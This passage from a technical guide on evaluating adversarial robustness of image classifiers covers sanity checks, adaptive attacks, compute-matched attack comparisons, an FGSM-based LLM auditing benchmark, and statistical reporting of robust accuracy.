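We can't attribute that half point to any one of the savings. At this accuracy, the score on a random quarter of the test set typically differs from the score on the whole set by about 0.8 points, so the choice of images could explain the gap by itself. Wang used the same images for every network, so an easy sample would have raised all the scores.

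On the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's results, the targeted Auto-PGD attack alone came within 0.30 points of the full suite, so removing FAB could have changed the result by no more than that. On Wang and Zhang's network, which had gradients that were harder to follow, removing FAB could have changed the result by up to 2.80 points. An omission that makes little difference on conventional adversarially trained networks may therefore matter much more on an unusual defence.

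Wang adds a new final layer to existing networks and reports gains of 0.4 to 5.6 points on CIFAR. He argues that using less compute for the attacks doesn't affect the comparison because both versions face the same attacks. That is true only if the reduced attack suite misses equally many adversarial examples on both versions, which it may not, because his new layer makes sudden jumps that the original doesn't.

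His "worst case" is also the minimum accuracy across the attacks. Taken literally, this is the weaker rule, which would give 50% in the example above, but his code may combine the results image by image.

### Sanity checks

Some warning signs of a false score also serve as routine checks. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide partly as a checklist for catching evaluation mistakes, and three of the checks need hardly any extra work:

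- **Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks.** They can correct their direction as they go, so if FGSM does better, the step size is probably bad or the gradients misleading.
- **Accuracy should fall as ε grows.** A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation, so a rise means that the attack has missed some adversarial examples.
- **An unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero.** An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one that the network assigns to another class.

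Removing the limit on distance often exposes a faulty attack. Cinà and colleagues ran this check on CIFAR-10, allowing each attack 2,000 passes through the network. Implementations of the L-infinity Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 86.2% of images, and one version of a boundary-following attack succeeded on 42.9%. The networks can't have been robust at unlimited distance, so the attacks must have failed or run out of passes.

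An evaluation can pass these checks and still be wrong. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for a particular defence. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, which came from three leading machine-learning conferences.

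"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines thirteen defences chosen to cover a range of ideas, so its results don't estimate how often defences fail. They do show that running an attack labelled adaptive isn't enough. Many of the papers proposing these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques. They read each paper and its code, guessed why the original attack had failed, wrote a loss function that avoided the problem, and revised it when the new attack fell short. Their attacks were simpler than the original ones. Where they could, they ran gradient descent on the whole defence, including any preprocessing. If a defence had many parts, they looked for one or two whose failure would make the rest fail.

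They also warn against inconsistent losses, where a higher loss doesn't always mean a better attack. Cross-entropy can have this problem because it depends only on the true class's probability. Suppose one perturbation lowers that probability to 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, while another leaves it at 0.35 but gives a single rival 0.45. The first has the higher loss, but only the second causes an error. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly would therefore choose the first, and the image would be wrongly counted as robust.

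Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples, so the attack must fool both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues often did this by perturbing the input until its internal features in the network matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which makes the input hard for a detector to reject.

Combining a defence with adversarial training can make a weak attack harder to notice. Tramèr and colleagues found that the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers claim it is stronger than either part. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples with the defence in place, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

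Researchers disagree about whether software could do all this. Croce and Hein blame poor evaluations on the lack of a protocol that works without tuning, while Tramèr and colleagues say adaptive attacks can't be automated. Xiao and co-authors' network appears in both papers, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50% without any adaptation. So an automatic suite can catch some defences that break gradients on purpose. But it can't look for a weakness its designers never considered, so step 6 is still needed after AutoAttack.

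Wang's evaluation is a reasonable recent attempt to adapt attacks to the defense being tested. His final layer makes a hard choice between classes, so he attacked two smoother substitutes for the network, one with a soft choice and one with the original final layer, and tested the resulting images on the real network. He also ran Square Attack on the real network. But his layer's output for one image depends on the other images in the same batch, so the threat model should specify who chooses those images.

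*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of new defences and successful attacks, and concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text.

### Counting computation

To show that one attack is better than another, an evaluation must give both the same amount of computation, though attacks can give valid upper bounds on a network's robustness without this. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues capped every attack at 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

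The comparison used passes through the network because iterations aren't comparable across attacks. One attack may restart several times within a run, while another may compute two gradients per iteration. Running time isn't comparable either, because it depends heavily on the software. Two libraries' versions of iterated FGSM and PGD used almost the same number of passes, but one took 692 seconds and the other 282.

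The table gives some of the optimality scores for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, as percentages of a perfect match.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 775 | 755 | 97.5 |
| Iterated FGSM | 999 | 989 | 94.6 |
| FGSM | 40 | 20 | 62.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,321 | 640 | 62.5 |
| DeepFool | 129 | 128 | 46.8 |

Auto-PGD aimed at several classes scored 97.6. No attack reached 100, which supports running more than one.

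The attacks shared a cap of 2,000 passes but did not all use the same number. FGSM used only 60, mostly to search for the smallest perturbation budget at which it succeeded, and it can't use the other 1,940. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally takes thousands of steps, so its low score shows that it works badly at this cap but is little evidence of how it would perform in longer runs.

The same accounting works for second-order attacks. Estimating a Hessian-vector product by finite differences takes one extra gradient, so an attack with $h$ products per step uses

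$$\text{runs} \times \text{steps} \times (1 + h)$$

gradients. Five runs of ten steps with 20 products each come to 1,050, so the fair opponent is PGD with five runs of 210 steps. An exact product from automatic differentiation takes longer than an ordinary gradient, and the evaluator should time both on the network and convert. Gradients averaged over random noise count individually, and so do any that a line search uses.

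A second-order attack is worth trying when the gradient vanishes but the curvature doesn't, or when the evaluator can compute only a few gradients. In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluator runs it near the end, on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, and separately runs PGD on those images with a logit-based loss and the same number of extra gradients. Curvature helped if the second-order attack breaks images that PGD still can't, but if PGD breaks the same ones, the gain came from the extra computation.

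### FGSM in current audits

FGSM is still used as a main test of robustness. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model audits a small medical prediction model by following written instructions. FGSM contributes 35% of the final security score, and the rest comes from tests of privacy, calibration and distance to the decision boundary.

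None of the audited models is a neural network. Two of the three types are built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the auditor attacks them using the gradient of a logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data. This makes the test a transfer attack for those models. The test perturbs 100 patients' records and measures AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The component score is 1 minus the fall in AUROC.

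On both datasets, the adversarially trained tree model scored a perfect 1.0. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether the model resists the attack or the logistic regression never found a harmful direction.

The scoring formula is also lenient. A model whose AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, no better than guessing, still scores 0.5, although the paper's text says it would score near zero. The adversarially trained breast cancer model has an overall score of 90.41 and a verdict of "production". If a stronger attack reduced its AUROC to 0.5, its overall score would drop to about 73, and its verdict would still be "conditional".

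A low score is much better evidence than a high one. The logistic regression model for breast cancer scored 0.004, so small changes to its inputs almost completely reversed its rankings. FGSM suits that model because a single signed step is optimal for binary logistic regression when the gradient is correct.

As auditors in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11. This shows that two of the three language models could carry out the specified tests, but not that the tests were strong enough to justify a verdict on the medical models.

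FGSM can generally show that a network is vulnerable and quickly flag a new version that does much worse than the last. It can't certify that a network is robust or rank adversarially trained networks.

### What to disclose

A reader should be able to repeat the evaluation and see how hard the evaluator tried. That requires:

- the threat model, including the pixel scale on which ε is measured
- the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and the accuracy on them without an attack
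- each attack's library and version, loss, step size, steps, restarts and target classes
- the number of gradients and forward passes per image
- the accuracy under each attack alone and under the image-by-image worst case, preferably at several budgets
- the adaptive attacks tried, including those that failed
- the code, the network's weights and the adversarial images

The choice of library matters even for Auto-PGD. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 97 on ImageNet under L-infinity, while the original scored 39.1. They point out that the two used different default losses, but that may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

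The report should also give the sampling error. If 40 of 100 images survive every attack, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 31% to 50%. With 4,000 survivors out of 10,000, it runs from 39% to 41%. Eniolade gives such an interval, 39% to 80%, for GPT-4o's 11 successes in 18 runs.

This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. It estimates how often the chosen attacks would fail on similar images, so true robust accuracy could be below the entire interval if the attacks are weak.

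When two networks face the same images, the evaluator should compare them image by image. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 60 survive only on network A and 30 only on network B, so A leads by 3 points. The standard error of that lead is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{60 + 30 - \frac{(60-30)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.94 \text{ points}$$

and a 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. If both accuracies are near 50%, treating the two results as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and A's lead would look like chance.

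Testing a claim about a training method, rather than about one trained network, requires several training runs. In Pan's CIFAR-10 experiments, the results of FGSM training with a random start varied between runs by far more than the sampling error from a full test set.
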